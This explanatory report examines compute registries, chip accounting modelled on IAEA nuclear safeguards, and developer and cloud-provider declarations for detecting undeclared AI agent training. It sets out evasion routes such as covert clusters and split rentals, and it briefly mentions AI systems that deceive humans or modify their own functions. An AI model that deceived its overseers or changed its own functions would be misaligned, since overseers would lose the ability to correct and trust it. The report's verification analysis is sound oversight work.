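# Compute registries and the detection of undeclared large AI training runs

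## Training runs, compute and the exemption to be policed

A compute registry is an official record in which owners must declare their AI training runs, the chips that perform them, or the data centres that house those chips. Proposals for registries come mostly from people who want governments to know who is building the most capable AI systems, and where. Because owners can leave things out, the proposals usually include ways to find omissions: inventories of chips, identity checks on the customers of cloud providers (companies that rent out computers), and monitoring of data centres and their electricity use.

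One idea for regulating AI depends especially heavily on these tools. It would restrict the training of AI agents, meaning systems that pursue goals by acting in the world, but exempt the training of AI that only predicts and explains. The exemption works only if someone can detect undeclared agent training.

### What a training run is

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that together turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers. The developer's software gives the model an example, measures the error in its output, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. For a large language model, the software repeats this process over trillions of words.

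Developers usually train models in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict how a passage of text continues. It gains much general knowledge this way, because predicting the next line of a chemistry paper requires knowing some chemistry. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rewards successful attempts, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely.

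The distinction between a predictor and an agent roughly matches the distinction between these stages. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that a language model trained only to match the distribution of human text has no goals of its own. It typically acquires them through instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of instructions carried out, and through reinforcement learning on human feedback. But they add that even the untuned model can serve as an agent if the software around it writes a goal into each input. A developer can also start agent training from a pre-trained model that was lawful to make. Only the later training is then restricted, so a rule based on size has to specify whether the stages are counted together or separately.

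Every stage consists of an enormous number of multiplications and additions. This work is called "compute" and is counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Developers do it on specialised chips, such as Nvidia's H100, that carry out very many operations at once. They need many of these chips, partly for speed and partly because a large model does not fit in the memory of one chip or even a few. The chips also have to exchange results constantly. A 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk described hundreds or thousands of processors racked together and joined by cables, and explained that training takes longer the farther apart they are. It also roughly estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on laptops would have taken about 10,000 of them running for a month. The laptops would have cost $24 million, compared with perhaps $4 million to $12 million for the actual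 training when the model came out. The comparison understates the disadvantage of using laptops, since nobody could have made such a setup work at the time.

The amount of compute in a run follows from four quantities:

compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Speed here is the chip's peak, in FLOP per second. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak used for useful work, and it is well below one because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. An H100 peaks at roughly 10^15 FLOP per second in the number format common in training. At 40% utilisation, it performs about 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second.

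California law treats a model as a frontier model if its training run exceeds 10^26 FLOP. At 4×10^14 FLOP per second, a single H100 would need 2.5×10^11 seconds, or nearly 8,000 years, to complete a run of that size. Finishing it in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, would take about 29,000 H100s.

A developer can use fewer chips by training for longer. Spread over a full year, the same run needs about 8,000 chips. A smaller run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 2,900 chips for 100 days. Newer chips are faster, so a chip count alone means little, and analysts often convert to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing speed. If a verifier, the party that checks compliance, knows how many chips an operator runs and for how long, it can use the same formula to calculate the largest run those chips could have performed, whatever the operator has declared.

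By the standards of the leading developers, 29,000 H100s is not many. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reported in its June 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, that training compute had doubled roughly every six months over the previous decade. The board favours verifying compute because large clusters are physical and measurable, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and share.

### An exemption for AI that only explains

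The fullest case for treating predictors differently comes from the same 2025 paper, whose lead author, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the founders of modern machine learning. Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that combines a world model, which generates theories that might explain the available observations and assigns each a probability, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Asked whether a drug will lower blood pressure, for example, the system returns a probability, and in principle only one value is correct given the evidence. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, affordances (the ability to act on the world) and goal-directedness, and that taking away any one would remove most of the danger. Their design keeps the intelligence, removes the goals and limits affordances to reporting probabilities. They want the system to speed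 up scientific research, to act as a guardrail that vetoes risky actions by other AIs, and to help people build still more capable AI safely. In the short term they would adapt an existing frontier model as a guardrail, and in the long term they plan to train a new kind of system from scratch.

A regime might exempt non-agentic systems to make an agreement easier to reach and keep. Companies and countries are competing to build agents, each fearing to fall behind, and Bengio and colleagues see global coordination as the only way out. They suggest that coordination should be easier if people can get many of the benefits of AI by a safer route. A government that gives up only agents, rather than all large training runs, can still pursue possible medicines and so has less reason to cheat.

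The exemption makes the verifier's work harder. Bengio and colleagues expect a Scientist AI to become safer and more accurate with more compute, because more compute brings it closer to the one correct answer. If they are right, its developers will want very large runs. To enforce a flat cap on compute, a verifier only has to measure the size of each run. With the exemption, a lawful run and a forbidden one may use the same number of chips for the same number of weeks, so the verifier can't tell them apart by size.

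The exemption also does not settle what happens after training. Bengio and colleagues concede that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and acting on the answers. This would not require a new training run, so a registry of runs would not record it. Bengio and colleagues look to guardrails, security and law to deal with this, and a regime that exempted their system would need those as well.

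No law or bill containing such an exemption appears to exist as of December 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the nearest American bill in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary of the bill, defines the systems to be banned by what they can do. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Only the second test relates to agency, so a strong enough Scientist AI could meet the first on knowledge and reasoning alone. The summary contains no exemption for non-agentic AI.

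The bill would also pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department has set rules. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause covers systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, which by the formula is about 2,900 H100s running for 100 days. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), but the bill exempts only systems below the threshold, regardless of their purpose.

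The bill also bans any system with even one of six "precursor" characteristics, which comes closer to targeting agency but still doesn't do so. Some of the six, such as the capacity to deceive humans or to modify its own functions, do sound like traits of an agent. But the first, quoted in Reason's hostile commentary *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Bengio and colleagues want their Scientist AI to help with that research, so a successful version might well fall under the ban. The bill is unlikely to become law soon. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave it long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress.

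### How agent training could escape

Suppose a regime adopted the exemption anyway. Developers would have to declare every run above a training threshold and could not train agents above it. Agent training could escape the ban in several ways.

An operator could carry out a large training run at a declared data centre and never enter it in the registry. The verifier would know about the building and the chips but lack a true account of how the chips were used during the run. The run could also take place on a covert cluster, a group of AI chips whose existence the operator has hidden from the verifier. A developer without chips could rent them, splitting the compute among several customers so that none looks large enough to report. The UN Scientific Advisory Board raises a related problem, the renting of data-centre capacity in other jurisdictions. Finally, the developer could declare the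 run with the correct chips and dates but register the system as a Scientist AI when it is really an agent. Each method adds expense, delay or a risk of exposure for the developer.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) ask whether declarations are correct and complete, two tests familiar from nuclear inspection. A declaration is correct if its contents are true, and complete if it omits nothing that belongs there. Unregistered runs, covert clusters and split rentals are failures of completeness, because the registry is missing an entry for a large run. Registering a run under the wrong heading is a failure of correctness, because the entry exists but is false.

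Omissions from a registry and entries under a false heading require different evidence. Omissions leave physical traces, such as chips, chip time, buildings and power use that no entry explains. To detect a false heading, a verifier needs information about the computation itself, such as the training code, the data or the finished model. Registries, chip inventories, customer checks and site monitoring are tools for finding omissions. They can help establish that a large run took place, but they provide little evidence of whether the model was being rewarded for pursuing goals.

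For the same reason, a sensible regime would exempt Scientist AI from the restriction but not from the registry. If developers of exempt systems did not have to declare their runs, anyone caught with a large unregistered run could claim it was exempt, and the verifier would again have to examine code. If every large run must be registered, whatever its purpose, an unregistered run is already a violation. Baker and colleagues take this approach in their scheme, under which organisations would declare the large AI clusters they own and how they use them, including for running finished models and for work unrelated to AI.

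Their scheme divides verification into three main tasks. The first is to check declared uses, confirming both that the operator did the work described and that the work obeys the rules. The second is to account for the capacity of known data centres, so that no large part of it goes to something undeclared. The third is to make sure that there are no unknown clusters, either standalone or inside a known data centre. The routes by which agent training might escape fall under these tasks as follows.

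| Route | What is wrong with the registry | Task that should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared run at a declared site | Some of the site's chip time is missing | Accounting for known data centres |
| Run on a covert cluster | The chips are missing | Finding unknown clusters |
| Rented compute spread over several customers | The link between the customers is missing | Accounting for known data centres, with related customers added together |
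| Agent run entered as exempt | Nothing is missing, but the heading is false | Checking declared uses |

Split rentals fit least well, because each provider's books may balance, and only someone who can see across customers, and perhaps across providers, can tell that the pieces belong together. Baker and colleagues treat chips in many locations as one cluster if a single entity controls them, so scattering a run does not take it outside the rules. However, a verifier might not be able to find out who controls which chips.

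Baker and colleagues also limit the scheme to large-scale use, loosely defined as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Checking anything smaller, they argue, would mean intruding on smaller clusters and even consumer hardware. By the formula, 3,000 H100s working for 90 days perform about 9×10^24 FLOP, so the threshold is somewhere near the 10^25 in the Sanders and Casar bill. Baker and colleagues note that it could be much higher, at hundreds of thousands of chips, because frontier development was already near that scale in early 2025.

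Within those limits, the whole regime is only as good as its weakest task, because an operator who means to cheat will pick the route with the lowest chance of discovery. If inspectors would catch nine in ten false entries and nine in ten unregistered runs at known sites, but only two in ten covert clusters, the regime's chance of catching a careful cheat is closer to two in ten than nine in ten. Baker and colleagues note that an operator might also combine a little undeclared work at a known site with a little on a covert cluster, each too small to count as large. To allow for this, they propose setting the threshold for "large" in each task at, say, half the size that the regime as a whole is meant to catch.

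## Nuclear material accountancy and what carries over to chips

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has checked countries' declarations of nuclear material for more than fifty years. For the first twenty, it mainly checked whether the declarations were correct. It began seriously checking whether they were complete only after it learned how much Iraq had left out. In 2024 it applied these checks, called safeguards, in 190 states, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. People who write about AI agreements often use the IAEA as a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to verify rules on chips, describes physical inspection as the most straightforward method and the one with the strongest precedent.

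Nuclear material, like AI chips, has lawful uses. Power stations run on uranium and plutonium that could, in certain forms, go into bombs, so countries keep the material but declare it and let inspectors check the accounts. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that the agency concentrates on material because obtaining it is the hardest step in making a weapon, while designing and assembling a bomb is relatively simple. Baker, who later led the RAND paper on AI verification, sees chips as the best equivalent for AI.

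### How the accounts work

Accounting begins at the plant. The operator divides it into material balance areas, drawn so that staff can measure whatever enters or leaves each area and, when necessary, the stock inside. Staff record every transfer. Periodically, usually once a year, they also measure everything present. They can then close the balance for the period:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

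The expected stock is the opening stock plus receipts minus shipments, and the closing stock is what staff found. In its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), the IAEA also counts new production as an increase, and radioactive decay and measured waste as decreases. The national authority sends the accounts to the IAEA. Inspectors examine the plant's records, remeasure some of the material, and match shipments that one area reports with receipts that another reports.

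Suppose a store opens the year with 400 fuel assemblies, receives 60 and ships 50. It should close with 410. If inspectors count 409, measurement error can't explain the difference. Where material comes in countable items, the IAEA expects the unaccounted amount to be zero and investigates any other result, though the cause may turn out to be a bookkeeping mistake.

The accounts at plants that handle powders and liquids almost never balance exactly, because instruments are imperfect and material sticks to equipment. At Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant in 2007, according to figures from CNIC, a Japanese citizens' group, the closing stock fell short of the opening stock plus the year's production by about 0.3% of that production. The account divides the difference among items such as waste, decay and material unaccounted for. Inspectors at such plants have to judge whether a gap is bigger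 than ordinary error would produce, and whether it is big enough to matter.

The agency judges amounts of material against the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. It is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment before it is usable in a weapon. These figures allow for losses in manufacture. Baker notes that critics think them too high by a factor of two to eight.

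Inspectors also need to notice a loss in time to respond. The IAEA estimates that turning plutonium metal into finished bomb components takes 7 to 10 days, while starting from low-enriched uranium takes 3 to 12 months. Its timeliness goals reflect such differences. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) lists them as one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The agency can relax these goals in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared activity.

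The agency also sets a detection probability, the chance of noticing the loss of a significant quantity if it happens. For the most sensitive material it aims for 90% to 95%, according to Baker. The false-alarm rate is the chance that the accounts appear to show a loss when nothing is missing. The agency generally keeps this rate low, for example at 1%. If a smaller gap in the accounts triggers an alarm, inspectors can catch smaller losses, but they will also investigate honest operators more often.

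### When the error is larger than the bomb

A large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, might handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. The IAEA expects an error of about 1% in closing the material balance at such a plant. That is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

The 80 kg is a standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, and the smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is larger still. To limit false alarms to 5%, they should raise the alarm only if the gap exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. But a true loss of 132 kg would trigger the alarm only half the time, since error is as likely to shrink the measured gap as to enlarge it. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger:

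detection threshold = 2 × 1.645 × 1% × 8,000 kg ≈ 263 kg

This is about 33 significant quantities. Lyman recounts that Marvin Miller of MIT made the same calculation for Rokkasho in 1990 and got 246 kg. If someone took just 8 kg over the year, the alarm would go off about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if nothing were taken, so an annual balance is almost useless for detecting a theft of that size. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, warned decades ago that uncertainties at large plants could hide the diversion of significant quantities.

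Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, collected cases in which such gaps stayed open for years. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, powder stuck to the equipment, and the unaccounted amount grew to about 69 kg by 1994. The IAEA could not rule out that 8 kg had been diverted. The operator resisted cutting open the equipment until a campaign group made the dispute public. Bringing the gap below 10 kg then took more than two years and $100 million. In 2003, Japan admitted that measurements at a reprocessing plant in Tokai since 1977 showed 206 kg less plutonium than estimates of the incoming material implied. A few months later, it attributed all but 59 kg to waste and decay. Lyman's complaint is that nobody could promptly rule out theft in these cases, though he doesn't claim that any occurred.

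One remedy is to close the balance more often. The example plant handles about 154 kg a week, so a 1% error is only 1.5 kg, and by the same formula inspectors could detect a sudden loss of about 5 kg. But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so operators have to estimate what is in the equipment while it runs, which introduces new errors. Repeating a measurement also doesn't remove an instrument's constant bias, so a slow loss is harder to detect than a sudden one. The operator of Thorp, a British plant, described its frequent accounting as fully operational in 2001. Yet when a pipe there later leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, the accounts showed no sign of it for eight months, though they still revealed the leak before the plant's safety instruments did.

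Inspectors therefore add methods that depend less on precise measurement. They put seals on containers and cameras in storage rooms, so that an old measurement remains valid if nobody has touched the material. They compare buildings with their declared designs and make some visits at random times. Where there are too many containers to check, they take a random sample, using a formula from the IAEA:

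sample size = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of containers, β is the accepted chance of missing the loss, and D is the number of containers that a significant quantity would have to come from. Suppose a store has 1,000 cans, each containing 2 kg of plutonium. If 8 kg is missing from just four cans, inspectors have to check 438 cans for a 90% chance of picking at least one of the four. A rough check is enough, because those four cans will be empty. If the loss is spread over 40 cans, inspectors need to sample only 56, but they must measure each one precisely. In practice, inspectors use both rough checks and precise measurements.

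### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

All these methods apply to sites that a country has declared. Under the comprehensive safeguards agreements that most countries signed from the early 1970s, the agency had little ability to look anywhere else. Iraq had signed one, but after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that it had come close to making a nuclear weapon in a secret programme, partly in buildings next to the ones they had been visiting. Iraq planned to divert uranium from a declared reactor but never did, so better accounts at the declared sites would not have exposed the programme.

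Baker lists several reasons why the negotiators left such a large gap. They expected national intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, and they thought few countries could build everything a weapon requires on their own. They also doubted that states would let inspectors go wherever they liked, and the IAEA had no good method for finding hidden sites. Baker calls these assumptions fragile. Intelligence agencies did not expose Iraq's programme in time, and the other assumptions grew less true over the years.

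The agency first used powers it had neglected, such as taking environmental samples. In 1993 it began developing ways to test completeness as well as correctness. This work led in 1997 to the model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that each country adopts separately. A country that adopts it must report on much more, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), and all the buildings on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places at short notice and, with some restrictions, take samples elsewhere in the country. They wipe surfaces with a cloth and look for particles of nuclear material that no declared activity explains.

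The protocol changes what the agency can conclude. According to Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament website, the IAEA concluded for 2021 that all nuclear material in 72 countries remained in peaceful use. It was still evaluating another 60 countries for undeclared material. For 45 countries with a comprehensive agreement but no protocol in force, it could conclude only that the declared material remained in peaceful use.

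Even with the protocol, inspectors have no comprehensive method of their own for finding secret sites, and Baker concludes that tips from intelligence agencies are irreplaceable. The IAEA has investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities in four countries, and its routine procedures did not lead it to any of them. It acted mainly or entirely on tips in Syria, North Korea and Iran, and in Iraq it had exceptional powers from the UN Security Council after the war.

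### The record of nuclear verification

Baker reviewed the record of nuclear non-proliferation agreements, arms limitation agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia, and nuclear test bans. For each kind of agreement, the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failure. As far as is publicly known, no country has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. Weaker systems did fail. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while under comprehensive agreements, and the IAEA did not notice.

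This is encouraging, but it is limited evidence that inspectors can detect diversion. If nobody has tried to take a significant quantity from a declared plant, inspectors have never had to catch anyone doing it, and Lyman's figures suggest that at the largest plants the material balance alone would probably have missed it. Seals, cameras and surprise visits may have deterred potential cheats, or countries that wanted a bomb may have found a secret site more promising. Baker also describes the Additional Protocol as nearly untested against secret weapons work. The one known exception is Iran, where samples revealed unexplained uranium particles at three undeclared sites, though it is unclear how long after the activity the particles were found.

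A programme that stayed secret would not appear in the record. Baker thinks there are few of these, because countries that want weapons for deterrence or prestige have reason to announce them, and new governments sometimes reveal what their predecessors did. The argument is weaker for AI, because the owner of a secretly trained agent could use it for years without telling anyone how it was made.

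Baker's "qualified optimism" about AI depends on preparation. Engineers first need to develop affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing their users' secrets. Governments should also start with a limited system whose powers they can expand quickly. The second recommendation comes directly from the Iraqi experience. Because the Additional Protocol needed separate approval in each country, many states still had not adopted it decades later. A chip registry limited to declared data centres, with no agreed way to investigate other buildings, would repeat the mistake.

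### A balance for chips

The same accounting works for a country's chips:

unaccounted chips = opening stock + made + imported − exported − scrapped − present

An imaginary country starts the year with 1,000,000 H100s. It makes none, imports 400,000, exports 50,000 and scraps 30,000, so it should end the year with 1,320,000. If inspectors can find only 1,305,000, then 15,000 are unaccounted for. Running for 100 days at 40% utilisation, those chips could perform about 5×10^25 FLOP, which is half of California's threshold for a frontier model and five times the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill.

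The gap is about 1% of the stock, the same proportion as the expected error at the reprocessing plant. But chips are countable, like fuel assemblies, so measurement error cannot explain it. The explanation may be innocent, such as a lost shipping record or an unrecorded disposal, but someone can look for it chip by chip if every chip has its own identifier. This is probably the greatest advantage chip accounting would have over nuclear accounting.

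Another advantage is that advanced chips are made in few places. Baker found that TSMC, Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC each reported fewer than 20 modern factories, and only some of those make the most advanced chips. By comparison, the IAEA safeguards about 700 facilities. If inspectors could monitor production at the chip factories, they could record every new chip before anyone could use it.

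Baker sketches how such a system might work, though he says it is not a policy recommendation. Data-centre-grade chips would be allowed only in factories, storage sites, data centres and scrapping facilities, or briefly in transit between them. Instruments on the chip-making machines would track output. At data centres, inspectors would choose identifiers at random from the register and ask to see the corresponding chips. They would also watch old chips being destroyed, or the owners would store them until they were obsolete. Concealment would still be possible, though it would take money and time and involve people who might talk, so Baker proposes several overlapping checks. By his count, anyone trying to hold many advanced chips at an undeclared location would have to get past at least five of them. Nobody has yet tried the whole system on chips, so confidence in it rests on how similar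 methods have performed elsewhere.

Sampling would be manageable if the aim were to find large violations. With 10 million registered chips, inspectors would need to ask to see about 2,300 to have a 90% chance of discovering that 10,000 were missing. To have the same chance of discovering that 1,000 were missing, they would need to ask to see about 23,000. Baker used a hypothetical stock of 2.5 billion chips and calculated that finding a violation of 100,000 chips would require 58,000 examinations a year, and finding one of 10,000 chips would require 580,000. For comparison, he estimates that the IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year in its inventories. The review *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers inspections deployable now, but notes that they are labour-intensive and do not provide continuous monitoring.

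Inspectors who sample a register at random can discover that a registered chip is missing, but they cannot select a chip that was never registered. A new regime would begin with a large stock of chips sold before anyone had to record them, and an error in the opening stock would carry through every later balance. The IAEA faced a version of this problem in North Korea, where its first inspections found that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared. For chips, inspectors could check the opening declaration against manufacturers' production and sales records. The number of chips already missing from those records bears on the case for a full inventory.

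### A significant quantity of compute

The IAEA's definition suggests an equivalent for AI, the amount of compute that might be enough to train a restricted system. Baker offers a rough figure of 10,000 to 100,000 chips used for a year. This is an assumption for calculating the cost of inspections and is not based on an analysis of which models would be dangerous. For comparison, Baker notes that Google trained PaLM, a 2022 large language model, on about 6,000 chips over two months.

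The figure depends heavily on the chip. In a year, 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 1.3×10^26 FLOP, slightly more than California's threshold, and 100,000 perform ten times as much. The scheme in the later RAND paper by Baker and colleagues could apply from about 10^25 FLOP, so even two papers with the same lead author imply quantities more than ten times apart. A regime would have to express its chosen quantity in compute or H100-equivalents.

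The total compute supplied by a missing chip grows every day it runs, whereas a missing 8 kg of plutonium is still 8 kg a year later. A covert cluster of 1,000 H100s would take about ten months to perform 10^25 FLOP, so whether it amounts to a significant quantity depends on how long it stays hidden.

The timeliness goal follows from the same arithmetic. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take a year on 8,000 H100s but only 29 days on 100,000. An annual inventory might be frequent enough to catch the slower run before it finished. To catch the faster one, inspectors would need to check at least monthly, as they do for separated plutonium.

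The nuclear system also sets different significant quantities for different starting materials, and an exemption for predictors would require a similar distinction for chips. A developer that already has a lawfully trained predictor has to hide only the agent training that follows. The significant quantity for that developer could be much smaller than for one without a predictor, and if the exemption succeeded, many developers would be in this position. Baker's range of 10,000 to 100,000 chips does not distinguish between the two cases.

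Physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, and Lyman noted in 2005 that the agency's goal of detecting 8 kg had not changed since Miller's calculation in 1990. The compute needed for a given AI capability, by contrast, falls as training methods improve, so a regime would also have to keep lowering its significant quantity or it would miss more and more of the training runs that mattered.

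### Where chips are harder

Nuclear inspectors can sometimes find evidence of past activity. Centrifuges scatter distinctive uranium particles that environmental sampling can pick up, and explosions produce waves that sensors can detect from far away. A network of about 300 monitoring stations detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. Baker sees no obvious equivalent to environmental sampling for AI. After a training run, the chips look the same as chips used for weather forecasting. Inspectors who arrive late may be able to prove that a cluster existed without learning what it did, unless someone kept trustworthy records or is willing to talk.

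They may also be too late to undo the damage. Recovering stolen plutonium takes it away from the thief, but a finished model is a file that its owner can copy to other computers before anyone seizes the chips. Late discovery would still help governments punish the violation and prevent the next run, but it might not remove the model. Prompt detection is therefore more important for AI than for most nuclear material.

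Seals are also less useful for chips than for nuclear material. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites the more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities as a precedent for monitoring chips. An unbroken seal on a container of plutonium shows that nobody has used the contents, but chips in a sealed server can still train anything, so the seal shows only that nobody has moved them. The comparison works better for chips that are switched off. The draft would require owners to power down chips when inspectors could not otherwise get enough assurance about their use, and inspectors would continually verify that the chips stayed off. For chips in use, a verifier would have to account for chip-hours as well as chips.

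The IAEA's most thorough checks have also never applied to the governments that a chip regime would most need to cover, those of the United States and China, where the leading AI developers are based. The agency's comprehensive agreements cover states without nuclear weapons. In the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as having them, which include these two, it checks only selected facilities, as NEI Magazine reports. The American and Soviet arms treaties, under which each side let the other's inspectors into its missile bases, may be a better precedent for them.

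Nuclear exemptions are much easier to check than an exemption for predictors would be. The IAEA can exempt small amounts of material, gram quantities in instruments, and plutonium that is mostly plutonium-238. An inspector can verify the amount with a scale and the isotope with a laboratory test, but has no comparable test to run on a chip to tell whether the model it trained was an agent. The nuclear rules do offer a useful precedent for tracking exempt activities. Under the Additional Protocol, countries still have to report the quantity, use and location of much of their exempt material. If they want to process or store it together with safeguarded material, the exemption ends. A similar rule for AI would end a predictor's exemption as soon as anyone used the predictor as the starting point for training an agent.

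## The case for declarations by developers and cloud providers

The IAEA's accounts of nuclear material begin with a declaration by the plant operator, and a compute regime could begin the same way. A legislature would require developers to declare their large training runs, and require data-centre operators and cloud providers to declare who used their chips. At first, inspectors would not have to enter any buildings and chipmakers would not have to change their designs.

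Declarations would take little extra work because developers and cloud providers already hold the information. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, and reason that a developer spending that much must have planned the run in detail. They wrote the study as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, and it does not represent the Commission's position. Cloud providers have to record how many chips each customer rents, and for how long, to bill for them.

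Governments would also extend duties that already exist. Developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU must document the compute, training time and energy used for each model, and give the regulator this information on request. Banks have long had to check who their customers are.

The greatest benefit of a duty to declare is that it makes secret training runs illegal. A prosecutor could prove the offence with a data centre's invoice and a registry that has no matching entry. Without the duty, an employee who reveals a secret run may be breaking a contract, even though the run itself breaks no law. The data centre also has its own records, staff and duty to report, so a developer can't hide a run alone. Both companies would have to break the law and keep their figures consistent for months.

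Declarations by cloud providers help detect undeclared training runs only if they are independent of developers' declarations and somebody compares the two. A registry that held only developers' declarations would help catch few developers other than careless ones.

### What an entry would hold

Erben and colleagues list what a developer could reasonably tell a regulator just before a run, including the number and type of chips for each phase of training, the expected utilisation, the method and assumptions behind the compute estimate, the shortest and longest likely duration, and a timetable. If the regime exempted predictors, the regulator would also need to know the purpose of the run and any exemption claimed.

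Suppose a developer declares that it will train a predictor on 12,000 H100s for 90 days, and the data centre files its own record of the same customer.

| Item | Developer's entry | Data centre's record |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Legal name and owners | Name on the contract, and who pays |
| Site | One named data centre | The same data centre |
| Chips | 12,000 H100s | 16,000 H100s |
| Time | 90 days | 120 days |
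| Compute at 40% utilisation | 3.7×10^25 FLOP | Up to 6.6×10^25 FLOP |
| Purpose | Pre-training | Chip use and network traffic typical of training |
| Claimed exemption | Non-agentic system | No evidence either way |

The regulator can first check the developer's entry against itself. Multiplying chips, speed, utilisation and time gives one estimate of compute. The design of the model gives another:

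compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Tokens are the words and fragments of words in the training text. For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to produce a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. If the developer says its model has 400 billion weights and will train on 15.5 trillion tokens, training will take about 3.7×10^25 FLOP, which agrees with the first estimate.

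Honest estimates by the two methods can differ by a factor of two. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a violation, so an entry that understated a run by a factor of five could pass. They suggest adding a third estimate, based on the energy used, but acknowledge that the developer supplies all of these figures and could make false ones agree.

The data centre's record is harder for the developer to control. In the example, it shows 20 million more chip-hours than the developer declared, enough for another 2.9×10^25 FLOP. The regulator would have to ask about the difference, which may be innocent because developers also use chips to run experiments, restart failed runs and serve finished models to customers. Even then, the provider's figures set only an upper limit on the size of the run, as Erben and colleagues point out.

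A provider can tell a good deal about a job without reading the customer's files. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) summarises *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) on what providers record. Providers know a job's hardware and duration because customers have to reserve both. To keep their equipment running, they also track energy use, traffic between machines, and data entering and leaving the cluster. Some record how busy each chip is. Providers don't collect code or training data, which would violate the customer's privacy.

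Without the code or data, the regulator would have to take the developer's word for the exemption, at least at first. Similarly, under European law, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. Erben and colleagues note that this is hard to show before training, when there is no model to examine. A developer claiming that a future system will not be an agent would have the same difficulty. Still, the claim would be on record, and if it proved false, the developer would have to answer for it.

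### When to declare, and what to count

Developers learn the size of a run gradually. According to Erben and colleagues, they typically know 3 to 12 months before training how many chips they could use, but any estimate of compute is very uncertain at that stage. Small-scale experiments greatly improve the estimate 2 to 6 weeks before training starts. Developers commit the chips between 2 weeks and a few days before training, which is when Erben and colleagues would require notification.

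The EU AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify after it learns that a model will exceed the threshold, so the developer could lawfully give notice after the run has started. This may be acceptable for a law that mainly requires developers to assess and reduce risks. A regime that banned some runs would need earlier notice, even if developers had to file a rough figure and correct it later.

A fixed date is also hard to apply to a model that the developer updates continuously. Erben and colleagues suggest that such a developer should give notice when it commits to a training programme that will exceed the threshold within a set period.

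Declarations would also count the compute from the original training towards the total for any later training, even if a different company performs it. Suppose one company trains a lawful predictor with 3×10^25 FLOP and another uses a further 10^24 FLOP to turn it into an agent. The second company would have to declare, because the total of 3.1×10^25 FLOP is above the European threshold of 10^25, so it could not present the agent training as a small, separate run. But the second company's data centre would record only the last 10^24 FLOP, which could easily be ordinary work.

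### What the existing laws register

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, came closest to a full set of declarations. It required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. As Erben and colleagues describe, it also required companies to report the existence and location of clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP per second, and required cloud providers to identify and report foreign customers who trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

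The order's threshold for reporting a cluster, a peak of 10^20 FLOP per second, corresponds to about 100,000 H100s. But 29,000 H100s can perform 10^26 FLOP, the threshold for reporting a training run, in 100 days. A company could therefore have owned a cluster large enough for a reportable run without having to report the cluster.

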